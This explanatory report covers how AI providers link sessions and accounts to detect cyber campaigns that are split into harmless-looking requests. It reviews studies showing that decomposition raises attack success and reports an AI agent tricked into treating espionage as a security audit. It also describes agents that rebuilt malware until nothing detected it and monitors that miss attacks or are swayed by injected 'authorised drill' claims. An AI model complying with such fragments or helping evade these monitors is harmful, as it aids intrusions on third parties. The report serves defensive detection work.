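# Linking sessions and accounts to detect cyber campaigns split across an AI service

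## How a cyber campaign is spread over sessions and accounts

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to large language models, programs that answer questions and write code on request. Many of these models now also work as agents, which run commands and operate other software for the customer. Some customers use that access to attack other people's computers. To stop them, a provider has to recognise the attack in its own records, where it may appear as a few separate conversations and a batch of automated calls, possibly under different customer names. Linkage means using evidence to group such pieces as the work of one operator, the person or group behind the activity. A campaign is everything the operator does toward one malicious goal, such as breaking into a group of companies.

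Operators sometimes deliberately split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, then combine the answers outside the service. This is called decomposition. For example, MITRE, a non-profit organisation that catalogues attackers' methods, records that the operators of a 2025 espionage campaign against about 30 organisations broke their attacks into discrete tasks for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

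### An intrusion in six requests

MITRE's catalogue, ATT&CK, sorts what attackers do into "tactics", which are roughly the stages of an intrusion. An attacker gathers information about the target (reconnaissance), gets a foothold (initial access), secures a way back in (persistence) and obtains wider permissions (privilege escalation). They then steal passwords, look around the network (discovery), move to other machines (lateral movement), gather files to steal (collection) and copy them out (exfiltration). Some attackers destroy or encrypt data instead. Attackers hide their activity throughout, and according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the April release of ATT&CK split hiding into two tactics, one for stealth and one for impairing defences. The order of the stages is loose, and attackers skip some or go back to earlier ones.

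In this invented campaign, an operator wants a freight company's customer records. The table gives only the purpose of each request.

| Purpose of the request | Stage it serves | Who else asks for this |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise what a company's public websites reveal about its software | Reconnaissance | A consultant preparing a first meeting |
| Find out whether a version of a web application has known flaws | Reconnaissance | An administrator planning updates |
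| Draft a notice asking staff to renew their passwords | Initial access | An IT helpdesk |
| List the users on a network who have administrator rights | Discovery | An auditor |
| Export a database's tables to compressed files | Collection | An engineer making backups |
| Upload a folder to cloud storage every night | Exfiltration | The same engineer |

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) strictly defines the relevant kind of task by three conditions. The service must refuse the harmful goal when someone asks for it directly. The attacker's own local model must be unable to finish the task without the service. That model must also be able to split the task into two or more requests, each of which a safeguard ought to allow when it sees only that request. Only the combined answers are enough to complete the task. The freight campaign fits if the operator could not write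 those scripts unaided. In practice, the second condition is probably too narrow, since an operator who could do all six jobs by hand may still use the service to do them faster.

### What a single request can settle

An auditor and an intruder both want a list of administrators, and they can ask for it in the same words. Security professionals call a capability dual-use when it has both legitimate and malicious uses.

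Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its model Claude Fable 5 into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems that accompany the model, block the dangerous requests. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its own systems. According to Anthropic, legitimate work in this category differs from harmful work in who is doing it and under what authorisation. A requester can claim both in a request but cannot prove them there. Most of the freight campaign falls below this category. On a plain reading of Anthropic's lists, the website summary and the check for known flaws count as low-risk dual use, and the last three rows of the table look like general IT administration, which Anthropic does not intend its classifiers to block.

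A provider can respond by blocking more. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, whose classifiers have what the company calls a safety margin. They block a large fraction of low-risk requests, and some benign ones, to let fewer dangerous ones through. Widening the margin raises both recall, which is the share of malicious cases that a detector catches, and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

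Even a low false positive rate can produce many more false alarms than detections, because harmless sessions greatly outnumber attack sessions. Azarafrooz's *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) describes a test set of about 1,100 sessions, of which about 1,000 contain no attack. A detector with a false positive rate of 5% would flag about 50 of those harmless sessions, which a team of analysts could manage. But attacks are probably far rarer on a real service than in that set. If one session in 10,000 belonged to an attack, a detector with 90% recall and a false positive rate of only 1% would produce about 111 false alarms for every attack session it caught.

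For dual-use work, the provider needs information from outside the request. One source is a check on the customer, such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a reviewed programme for people who do authorised security work. The other is whatever else the same customer has asked for, so it matters a great deal what counts as "the same customer".

### What a provider can observe

The smallest unit is the request, which is one message or one call from a program. Requests form a session, which is one conversation or one run of an agent with its own context (the text available to the model when it answers). The model does not carry that context over to the next session. For example, Anthropic explains that Claude Code starts each session with a fresh context, apart from instruction files the user wrote and notes the model saved for itself. The provider's logs, however, can outlast any session.

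Programs reach the service with an API key, a secret string that identifies the caller and the account to bill. Sessions run under this account, which is the customer's registered identity and may have several keys. Business customers usually register as an organisation with many members. Anthropic's *Workspaces* explains that an organisation can have up to 100 workspaces by default, each with its own members and keys, and that the service's responses normally include identifiers for the request, the workspace and the organisation. This makes it easy to sort traffic by customer, but sorting it by person is harder because only some of Anthropic's keys are tied to a named user. Others are tied to a piece of software, and an older kind has no owner and keeps working after its creator has left.

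Many people may use a single account, because customers build products on the model and sell them on. One key may then serve thousands of strangers. OpenAI asks these customers to attach a safety identifier, a string that stands for one end user, to each request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the identifier but does not require it. It also lets customers send a session ID for visitors who have not logged in, and that identifier lasts only as long as the session. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if an organisation sends no identifiers, the whole organisation may temporarily lose access when suspicious activity in its traffic passes certain thresholds. If it does send them, OpenAI may cut off only the affected user, after human review and warnings. Because the identifier marks a registration with the customer's product rather than a person, a blocked user could get a new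 one by opening another account, which OpenAI's *Safety checks* urges developers to prevent.

None of these units necessarily corresponds to one operator. One operator can register several accounts, and a criminal group can share one. Six employees of an IT support firm could also send the six requests in the table through one key within a week, for six different clients. A provider that assumed one person was using the key would mistake these requests for a complete intrusion.

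When OpenAI introduced safeguards for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, its *Cyber Safety* announced a plan to replace account-level checks with request-level checks in most cases, because the Trusted Access programme would not suit everyone whose account the checks had affected. A later OpenAI help page still refers to account-level checks. Request-level checks are gentler on honest customers because a mistake affects only one answer, but they bring back the problem of the administrator list.

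### The same six requests, arranged three ways

Suppose first that the operator sends all six requests in one session. When the operator asks for the upload script, the model and any classifier that reads whole conversations can also read the previous five requests, which include the freight company's name, the flaws in its web application, the notice to its staff and the export of its tables. An authorised tester could produce the same transcript, so the provider still cannot tell whether the work has permission, but it has good reason to ask.

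Now the operator opens six sessions under one account over a week, each with no context from the others. A classifier that processes one session at a time is given a backup script on Tuesday and a staff notice on Thursday, and neither is remarkable. All six sessions carry the same account identifier, so the provider can still link them and recover the sequence. This is hard because the account may contain hundreds of unrelated sessions, and only two of the six may name the freight company. The provider must also have kept the text. OpenAI applies additional checks to individual requests from business customers that have an arrangement called Zero Data Retention.

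Now suppose the six requests are split across three accounts, with two on each. One account appears to belong to a consultant who looks at websites and outdated software. Another could be a helpdesk that writes to staff and reviews administrator rights, and the third makes backups. A monitor that adds up everything a single account has done covers only a third of the campaign. Before the provider can weigh the six requests together, it needs a reason to believe that the accounts are linked, and the requests themselves may not provide one. The provider also has registration, payment and connection details for each account.

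### How splitting changes refusal

Separate sessions affect the model as well as the monitor, because a model that sees only a fragment of a task has less reason to refuse. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measured this effect before testing a detector that follows one user across sessions. The experiment used nine models and two scenarios, a phishing kit (a fake login page and an email that leads to it) and an incendiary device. Each model received each scenario's subtasks in three ways: all in one prompt, over several turns of one session, and each in its own session. With 20 runs per combination, the total was 1,080.

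| Delivery | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Single turn | 18.7% |
| Several turns in one session | 26% |
| Separate sessions | 37.4% |

The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. When Isak and Dressman sorted the failed runs into refusals and breakdowns, they found that refusals became less common as the delivery became more scattered, so the rise doesn't seem to come simply from models coping better with smaller jobs.

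The absolute numbers are less reliable. A language model graded the runs, counting one as a success if its combined output met at least half the points on a checklist. Isak and Dressman call this 50% threshold a convention. One of the two scenarios is unrelated to computers. Results also varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 showed no meaningful rise from splitting. In the phishing scenario, across all three deliveries, GPT-5 mini produced a login page in 81.7% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

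There is also evidence against the middle step, from one turn to several. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 75 real cybersecurity questions to eight models, first directly and then at the end of a dialogue that had worked through the task in stages. Compliance fell from 74.2% to 57.2%, with declines in six of the eight models. Of the 105 responses that switched from compliance to refusal, 57 mentioned the earlier dialogue, compared with 14 of the 298 that stayed compliant. The dialogues kept the original request in view, which may account for the disagreement with *Magnet*. If so, both results suggest that a model refuses more when the whole task is in its context, and a new session removes that context. The models also became more cautious on harmless questions, where compliance dropped from 199 of 200 to 180 of 200.

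The largest effect comes from biology. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, whose main set consists of 50 harmful multiple-choice biology questions that weak models without safeguards get wrong and safety-trained models refuse. GPT-5 answered about 1% of these questions when asked directly, but 48.3% of the sub-questions they were split into. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 3% and 42.0%. A weak model then used GPT-5's answers to pick the right option for 45.3% of the original questions, though that score includes some lucky guesses. Splitting lowered accuracy on questions that the stronger model was willing to answer anyway, so the gain came from getting past refusals.

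Brown and colleagues also made a small set of 15 cybersecurity questions. Splitting helped the attacker less on these, partly because the models refused fewer of them in the first place. The 48.3% is therefore a poor guide to what an intruder gains. An operator whose requests resemble ordinary IT work would get most of the answers in a single session, so extra sessions and accounts would mainly help keep the provider from seeing the requests together.

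## The signals that tie accounts together

If the requests against the freight company come from three accounts, the provider has to find something those accounts have in common. An indicator is an observable trace that investigators can match across cases, such as an email address, a domain name, a file or an IP address (the number that identifies a connection to the internet). Matches are easy to find because, on a service with a million customers, thousands of strangers share a network, a language or a favourite tool. A match is useful only if two accounts run by one operator are much more likely to produce it than two accounts run by unrelated people.

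### Registration and payment details

A customer who opens an account usually gives an email address, often a phone number and, for paid use, a payment method. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes an unusually direct link through an email address. OpenAI had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote phishing emails and worked on malware. According to outside reporting, at least one of the email addresses used to register the accounts had also been used to send phishing messages. The cluster's activity overlapped with that of groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity track as UNK_DROPPITCH and UTA0388.

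Strangers rarely share an email address, so this match is strong evidence of a link. The most likely innocent explanation is that an attacker took over the mailbox and sent phishing from it while its real owner had a ChatGPT account. The match connects only one account to the phishing. OpenAI describes the cluster as a whole by its language, targets and code.

Payment methods are more ambiguous, because an employer may pay for 50 employees with one card, and an agency may set up accounts for its clients. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation is not a cyberattack, but detecting it involves the same problem of linking accounts. Shared payment methods were one of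 several clues connecting the accounts Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, which also showed identical traffic patterns and kept coordinated hours. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its activity harder to recognise as a single campaign. Anthropic traced it through request metadata, the technical details that accompany a request, which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

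A new email address is free, while a new phone number or card takes more effort to get. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, describes people who ran influence operations through foreign phone numbers and rotated accounts. Different registration details are therefore very weak evidence that two accounts belong to different operators.

### Network infrastructure

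The provider records the IP address from which each request arrives. It may also find network addresses inside the requests, for example in a program that a user wants to debug. These two sources differ greatly in how useful they are for linking accounts.

The IP address a request comes from is usually weak evidence of whether accounts are linked. Everyone in an office or university may share one address, and a VPN sends many customers' traffic through the same exit. An operator can also change addresses within seconds. The Russian-speaking malware developer in OpenAI's report worked through proxies and short-lived hosting.

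Addresses inside the requests may belong to the attack itself. Malware often contacts a command-and-control server, a machine from which the attacker directs compromised computers. If two accounts configure software to contact the same unpublished server, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The security.com article *Node.js* connects an attack on a US financial technology company with malware that another firm had documented, because both used the same server address and port number. Even a trivial feature can help if it is rare. Stormshield's *Investigations into the mimicrat clickfix campaign* describes a server that returned an otherwise blank page with the words "hosting is blocked". A search for other servers with that page found five more addresses that delivered malware. The timing was lucky, because an ordinary error message was already replacing the page.

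Some matches of this kind point to the wrong party. The operators in Bitdefender's *Curly comrades new threat actor targeting geopolitical hotbeds* relayed traffic through legitimate websites they had hacked, so an investigator who followed the address would find a victim. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found one delivery network that could carry unrelated malware families at the same time, so two intruders who depend on it may have no other connection. According to ESET (2026), the Russia-aligned group Gamaredon hides its control servers behind commercial tunnelling and hosting services, whose addresses it shares with ordinary customers.

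Defenders also produce matches. An engineer who finds a strange domain in a company's logs may paste it into a chat and ask what it is. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) notes that Anthropic's September report includes indicators for security teams to use. Publishing a domain this way makes such questions more common, because it gives other analysts a reason to ask about it. A provider should therefore check whether the account mentioned the domain before publication, and whether the user was running the domain's server or investigating it.

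Attack infrastructure is also short-lived. DomainTools' *Chinese Malware Delivery Domains Part IV* covers 2,393 domains that delivered malware to Chinese-speaking users. Their average active life fell from 60 days in the first half of 2025 to 30 days in the second, and the operators went from using three domain registrars to eight. A provider that has kept its logs can still use an abandoned domain to link old sessions, but not to detect the operator's next account.

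### Targets named in prompts and tool calls

An agent needs the address of a company's network to scan it, so the target appears in the agent's tool calls (the commands it sends to other software) even if the user never explains the purpose. Operators can leave the target out of some fragments, but they cannot easily swap it for another because the target is the reason for the campaign.

A shared target is stronger evidence of a link when fewer other people are interested in it. If two accounts both ask about Microsoft, the provider learns nothing about whether they are linked. But a combination of targets can be distinctive even when each one is common. The users in OpenAI's phishing cluster targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and ethnic and political groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. Few people write to all of these under invented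 academic and industry personas.

Authorised work can still put strangers on the same target. Two consultants may test one client's systems. Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders to report security flaws, so dozens of people may probe the same company's website in the same week. In a training exercise, a whole class attacks the same practice company.

Operators also claim permission they don't have. CyberScoop reports that the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign tricked Claude into treating the operation as a legitimate security audit. A record of bounty payments doesn't prove permission either. Anthropic describes an intruder who had broken into and extorted two companies and claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from them.

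Two malicious accounts with the same target may also belong to separate operators. ESET observed a Russia-aligned group called UAC-0099 gaining access to organisations and then handing selected ones to another group, Sandworm. Both accounts in such a case deserve a ban, but an investigator who attributed them to one operator would look for the wrong accounts next.

### Code fingerprints

A code fingerprint is a feature that recurs across samples of software, such as a reused function, an encryption key or the name of a folder on the developer's computer. The simplest way to compare files is by hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, but changing one character in a file gives it a completely different hash. Fingerprints can survive many such changes. LevelBlue, a security company, found nine variants of one malicious installer component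 that all shared a template.

An AI provider has an advantage here over an antivirus company because it often sees the source code, with the developer's own names and comments, before it becomes a finished program. In OpenAI's phishing cluster, details of the users' code, written in the Go language, overlapped with malware that Volexity calls GOVERSHELL and Proofpoint calls HealthKick. The same users discussed AES, a standard encryption method, in detail but then protected their traffic with a simple fixed key. A fixed key can be a good fingerprint because it recurs in every copy of the program, although a key copied from a tutorial could also appear in unrelated code.

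The report's Russian-speaking malware cluster shows how evidence from code can be combined with evidence from outside the service. Its users asked for pieces of software that could steal browser passwords, run programs unnoticed and send files out through Telegram, a messaging service. OpenAI connected the accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because it saw the users posting evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for those groups. The posts don't establish that one person ran the accounts, so OpenAI's further judgement that one Russian-speaking operator managed several of them needs other support. OpenAI doesn't explain how it reached that judgement, but it notes that the operator kept returning to the same code in different conversations, as someone would with a long-running project.

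Widely available software is the main source of false matches. In the phishing cluster that OpenAI described, users asked for help with nuclei and fscan, open-source scanners that legitimate testers can also use. More elaborate tools are public too, such as PentAGI, a framework that runs AI agents through the stages of an intrusion. Anthropic found both a criminal group and a political hacktivist using frameworks of this kind, and says its cases were unconnected.

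Comparing code across accounts is harder for AI services because their own models write much of it. Elastic Security Labs' *PHANTOMPULSE* examines malware whose internal messages number each step, announce when a function starts and ends, and contain long dashes. The analysts take these as signs of a coding assistant. Two strangers who use the same assistant could both end up with such messages. A provider therefore has to discount whatever its model would write for anybody and give more weight to what the users supplied.

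### Working habits

People also leave patterns in when they work, what language they write in, how they phrase instructions and how they set up their agents. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a group of Korean-language accounts whose users worked on malware and control servers. As in the freight campaign, the work was split between accounts, and each seemed to stick to one job. One might be converting Chrome extensions for Safari while another configured VPNs on Windows servers. But many of the accounts were active in the same narrow windows, at hours that fitted the time zones of China and Korea.

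A software company in Seoul with one specialist per account could produce a similar schedule, but it would have less reason to draft phishing emails about cryptocurrency or extract saved browser passwords, as these users did. The activity overlapped with outside reporting on attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions and was consistent with what the security industry knows of North Korean groups. OpenAI still said it could not make the attribution independently.

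The timing of activity around holidays can also offer clues. ESET noticed that Gamaredon released many tool updates shortly before major holidays in Russia and Crimea, and none during or immediately after them. ESET took this as further evidence that the group's members are probably government employees. Many other people keep the same holidays, so the pattern helps narrow down a country and a type of job more than it helps identify a team.

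Automation weakens signals based on time. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group whose agents kept collecting documents and researching security flaws while their owners were away. Timestamps from such a system reflect its scheduler and are weak evidence of when anyone was working.

Prompt templates may hold up better, since people tend to keep instructions that work. In the distillation case, Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst. Anyone might send such a prompt once, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts. Its September report describes influence operations that reused instruction files almost word for word in hundreds of sessions. The people who produced the content didn't need to know one another, so a shared file may identify an organisation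 rather than a person.

Accounts may also share instructions for innocent reasons. A company that builds a product on the model may send the same instructions with every customer's request, and people copy popular prompts from the internet. A long, private instruction file with unusual wording is much better evidence of a link than a famous one-line prompt. Recording agent set-ups can also help with assessing risk. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and concluded that orchestration now separates high-risk from low-risk users better than technical skill does.

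### How weak signals add up

Investigators rarely rely on just one of these signals. Trellix, a security company, describes weighing low-confidence alerts, reused infrastructure and odd behaviour together, because each may look harmless on its own. Elastic Security Labs' *Fake Installers to Monero* attributes several campaigns to one operator because their infection chains disguise files the same way, use overlapping control servers and rely on similar lures.

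Bayes' rule turns this kind of weighing into arithmetic. The likelihood ratio of a match is the probability of seeing it if one operator holds both accounts, divided by the probability of seeing it if different operators do. The odds that one operator holds both are the probability that this is true divided by the probability that it is false. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio 1 × likelihood ratio 2 × …

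The prior odds are the odds that the accounts have the same operator before the provider looks at any signals, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The formula is valid if the signals are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the accounts had the same operator, a match on one signal wouldn't change the probability of a match on another.

Suppose a provider has identified one malicious account, and its operator also holds one of the million other accounts on the service. The prior odds that any given one of those accounts belongs to the operator are about one in a million. Suppose also that the likelihood ratio is 20 for a shared VPN exit, 5,000 for the same unusual target and 100,000 for the same private control domain. All these numbers are illustrative.

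| What matches | Combined ratio | Posterior odds | Probability of one operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN exit | 20 | 0.00002 | 0.002% |
| VPN exit and target | 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.1% |
| VPN exit, target and control domain | 10 billion | 10,000 | 99.99% |

The middle row is easier to understand as a count of accounts. If the operator's second account always matches, a ratio of 20 means that one unrelated account in 20 uses the same VPN exit, which is 50,000 in a million. One in 5,000 of those also has the same target, which leaves ten. The provider has then found 11 accounts, only one of which is the operator's. That justifies looking more closely at all 11 but not banning them all. The control domain alone would also give only 9.1%, because it too would match ten unrelated accounts in a million.

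The starting odds matter as much as the signals. If the provider searched only 1,000 accounts that had already set off a cybersecurity alert, the same VPN exit and target would give odds of 100 to one, or a probability of about 99%. But in practice the ratios would also be smaller, since people who do security work are probably more likely to use VPNs and be interested in the same targets.

Dependence between the signals can make the calculation badly wrong. Suppose the ten unrelated accounts with the same VPN exit and target belong to students on a security course, which gave them all the control domain for an exercise. The operator has also joined the exercise. Only these ten unrelated accounts in a million use the domain, so its ratio is still 100,000. But all 11 accounts match on every signal, so the true probability stays at 9.1%, while the formula gives 99.99%. If only one of the ten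 were on the course, the true probability would be about 50%.

Milder forms of this error are easy to make. Korean speakers are likely to be awake at Korean hours, so an analyst who gives full weight to both language and time zone counts much of the same evidence twice. The analyst can avoid this by estimating how often the whole combination occurs among unrelated accounts. That is hard to measure, because the provider rarely knows for certain which accounts are unrelated, and rare combinations leave few examples to check.

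### GTG-20006 and code that keeps changing

Code fingerprints are harder to rely on when an operator can rewrite the code at will. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an espionage operation, GTG-20006, that used Claude to rewrite its code. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reporting that links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

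The operators used AI agents to check whether security products were detecting their malware. When a product flagged a tool, the agents modified and rebuilt it repeatedly until nothing detected it. The new version then went onto disposable servers, ready for use against victims. Anthropic argues that, at least in theory, such an operator can get past new detections faster than defenders can write them. The operation has been reported to have lasted 130 days, but Anthropic's text gives no duration for it, only a date range for the cyber cases as a whole, December 2025 to August 2026.

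ReversingLabs, a malware analysis company, provides a partial outside check. In 25 days it received five builds of a stager, a small program that fetches the main malware. Each build had a different hash, so comparing hashes alone would not have linked them. ReversingLabs then used fuzzy hashing, which gives similar results for similar files, and found that the five belonged to two code variants. The changes between builds had therefore left a good deal of resemblance. Five files are a small sample, and ReversingLabs says its data cannot show whether AI produced them.

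Operators without such a system have also failed to keep their campaigns from being linked. TrendAI's *Earth Sirrush* follows another Russia-aligned group, UAC-0099, which passed targets to Sandworm, through four years of changing tools. 24tv.ua's *Ціль*, a Ukrainian news report on that research, says the group tried more than ten malware families and moved from the languages PowerShell and Go to C#. TrendAI still linked the campaigns through evidence including shared encryption routines, recurring traces of the developer and reused signature files. A member of its research team said no single indicator proved the link.

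Anthropic does not list what stayed constant in GTG-20006, but its account includes several details that may have. One operator used the handle "JackPoterz". Most of the targets were connected to Ukraine or to military drones, though the operators also broke into a North African government technology authority. Their recognisable tools included two families of Windows malware and a phishing platform. They also reused ways of reaching victims, such as abusing genuine sign-in pages for phishing and altering network records to send hotel guests to their own servers.

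The most useful signal for the provider may be the instructions used to produce the malware. The operators ran their workflows from Claude Code skills, which are reusable sets of instructions for the agent, and stepped in mainly to refine them. Rebuilding a program changes its hash, but the skill that produced it may be the same. The provider can also use its logs to see the cycle of testing, changing and retesting, which a victim's antivirus software cannot see. A company that tests security products would run a similar cycle, so the provider would still have to check where the finished programs went.

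Anthropic doesn't say which of these signals it used to link the activity. An operator who knew about them could evade some more easily than others. Changing a handle takes a moment, and a model could reword a skill about as easily as it rewrites malware. The targets would be harder to change, because dropping the Ukrainian ministries and the drone manufacturers would mean giving up most of the espionage.

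## Detectors that follow one user across sessions

If the freight company's attacker sends all six requests from one account, the provider only has to decide whether the sessions together form an attack. A stateful monitor is a detector that makes this decision by judging a request along with earlier ones.

The simplest stateful monitors assume that one identifier stands for one operator. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* points out that the encouraging results for these monitors come from tests in which the monitor can see the whole history across which the attacker shares answers. Even with that history, a monitor has to pick out the relevant requests, and designs differ mainly in what information they keep.

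### Keeping the most suspicious requests

The most obvious design stores a user's recent requests and gives them to a classifier together. Brown and colleagues tested it using fragments of questions from their own benchmark, mostly about biology, as harmful prompts. For harmless prompts, they used fragments of questions from WMDP, an older test of hazardous knowledge whose questions leading models almost never refuse to answer. The two sets cover similar subjects, so they are hard to tell apart.

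They first measured how well a classifier does on single prompts, using AUC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.60 on the fragments. Further training on a fifth of the prompts raised this to 0.76. The same classifier reached 0.89 on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to talk a model out of refusing. So even after training on this attacker's fragments, the classifier made many mistakes when scoring them one at a time.

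Giving the classifier a user's last 30 or so requests works well if half of them are harmful. But an attacker who also sends many ordinary requests pushes the harmful ones out of this rolling window. Brown and colleagues therefore built a buffer that keeps the 30 requests a classifier scores as most suspicious, instead of the latest ones. A second classifier reads those 30 together and labels the user as harmful or benign. The service then denies later requests from users labeled harmful. This method needs only a little storage and one extra call to a model.

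The researchers simulated users with between 10 and 400 earlier requests. The buffer raised the AUC of the retrained Llama Guard only from 0.76 to 0.79, but it raised the AUC of Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, from 0.71 to 0.86. The benefit is clearer in precision, the share of flags that are correct. The table gives precision when each detector catches 90% of its harmful cases.

| Share of a harmful user's prompts that are harmful | Precision, single prompts | Precision, buffer |
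|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

The buffer still works when harmful prompts become rare, but its precision is low throughout, with between four and seven false alarms for every correct flag. Brown and colleagues also list a false positive rate of 81% to 87% for the buffer. This appears to be the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of harmless users who got flagged, because it equals 100% minus the precision in every row. A provider couldn't safely block users automatically on this evidence, but it could use the flags to choose whose history an analyst should read.

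The design also depends on harmful fragments looking, on average, more suspicious than the user's other requests. That may be true of dangerous biology, but in the freight campaign, the script that uploads a folder every night may score no higher than anything else an engineer asks for that week, and so never enter the buffer. Brown and colleagues found that extra harmless requests could still increase false alarms for every classifier they tried. Their benchmark has so few cybersecurity questions that it provides little evidence of how well the buffer would work against an intruder.

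### Reading the entire history

A provider could give the complete log to a model that can read very long texts, which would avoid having to choose what to keep. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* compares this approach with a judge that reads one session at a time and with a buffer of 50 selected entries. The test has 54 scenarios, 26 with an attack and 28 without. Half of the harmless scenarios imitate the pattern of an attack, for example with a long run of routine approvals before one last request.

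In the second of the test's two versions, a model has reworded the suspicious messages to sound milder but left concrete details such as web addresses and file paths intact. Both the session-by-session judge and the model with the full log lost about half their recall on this version. Only the buffer kept its recall on both versions. Even the longest scenario took up less than a seventh of what the model could read at once, so the model with the full log had all the evidence and still overlooked attacks among the ordinary traffic.

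These results are suggestive at best. Detecting one more or one fewer attack changes recall by almost four percentage points, and every detector used models from the same family, Anthropic's Claude. The benchmark also highlights a danger that doesn't depend on these numbers. A log contains text the attacker wrote, and messages that were harmless in separate sessions may form an instruction to the auditing model when the provider joins them. The attacker can also add a final session claiming that everything before it was an authorised drill. If a detector withdraws its alarm for this reason, the benchmark counts the attack as missed.

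### FragBench's graph of tool use

*FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that works from an agent's actions instead of the user's wording. The paper recreates 24 campaigns from public reports, including the Russian-speaking malware cluster that OpenAI described and the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Investigators directly observed the attackers using a language model in 13 of the 24 campaigns, and AI use is unconfirmed in six others.

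A model divided each campaign into 4 to 16 fragments, and the researchers made 100 variants with different filenames, addresses and other details. They reworded the fragments until a classifier that read one fragment at a time no longer flagged them, so by design, detectors of that kind do little better than chance on this data. They then ran the fragments in an isolated test environment and recorded what the agent did.

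The detector turns these records into a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Each node is one tool-use event, such as a command the agent sent or the result it got back. The detector describes each event with 121 numbers, none of which represents the meaning of the text. Some give the tool, the size of the request and response, and whether the call succeeded. The rest summarise neighbouring events in the graph.

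Five types of edge can join a new event to an earlier one.

| Edge type | Joins two events when | Needs the same session? |
|---|---|---|
| Data flow | One is a tool call and the other is its result | Yes |
| Temporal | One directly follows the other | Yes |
| Shared session | Both occur in one session | Yes |
| Shared resource | Both mention the same file path, web address, hostname or IP address | No |
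| Argument similarity | The text sent to the tools is nearly identical | No |

Shared resources count for less the more common they are, because popular folders would otherwise link thousands of unrelated sessions. For example, the weight of an edge could be one divided by the number of events that mention the resource. If only two events mention a file called `freight-clients.tar`, the edge between them has a weight of 0.5. If 10,000 events mention the temporary folder `/tmp`, each of its edges has a weight of 0.0001.

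The similarity edge is meant to link events from attackers who change their session identifiers and give every file a random name. The detector condenses the text of each tool call into 64 bits so that similar texts produce similar bits. By default, it joins two events if their bits differ in at most eight places.

The detector then uses the union-find algorithm to group events connected by edges. Every event starts in its own group, and the algorithm merges two groups when the edges between them are strong enough evidence. If event A connects to B and B connects to C, all three end up together even if A and C have nothing in common. A single data-flow or temporal edge is always enough for a merge, while weaker evidence, such as a common resource or similar text, needs several edges that agree. Mehta and colleagues call each resulting group a chain.

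In the freight campaign, one session might export the customer database to a file and another might upload that file two days later. If the file's path is rare enough, a detector can use it to link the two sessions into one chain. The session that writes the notice to the company's staff shares no file with either, so it would probably be left out of the chain.

The researchers added connections between fragments when they built FragBench's data. Usually, one fragment saves its result to a file and the next receives the file's name. An operator who copies answers out of the service and combines them elsewhere may leave no such connection. Sessions are therefore probably easier to link in FragBench than they would be with a careful operator.

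Finally, a trained classifier estimates the probability that each event is malicious, and the chain's score is the highest probability of any event in it. If three events score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the chain scores 0.9. One revealing step is therefore enough to raise suspicion about a long campaign, but a harmless chain can also look suspicious if the classifier scores one event too high.

The edge rules for shared resources and similar text don't require the two events to come from the same user, so as written they could connect different accounts. But Mehta and colleagues present FragBench as a user-level detector, and none of their experiments splits one operator's campaign across several users. They also didn't measure how often these edges would connect unrelated users, such as two customers who paste the same commands from a tutorial.

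### What FragBench's scores mean

The researchers report their results as F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. Across all campaigns, the seven classifiers had F1 scores between 0.878 and 0.956. The best was a graph convolutional network, which repeatedly combines an event's features with those of its neighbours. The three conventional classifiers received the same 121 numbers but didn't process the graph itself, and they scored between 0.878 and 0.905. Most of the useful information seems to be available from an event and its immediate neighbours.

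The scores for individual campaigns are much lower, and oddly, the best model's overall score of 0.956 is higher than its score on any one of them. It scored 0.814 on both GTG-1002 and a generic exercise in exploring a company's user directory, 0.771 on the Russian-speaking malware cluster, and just 0.063 on Operation Dream Job, which Google's threat researchers had documented.

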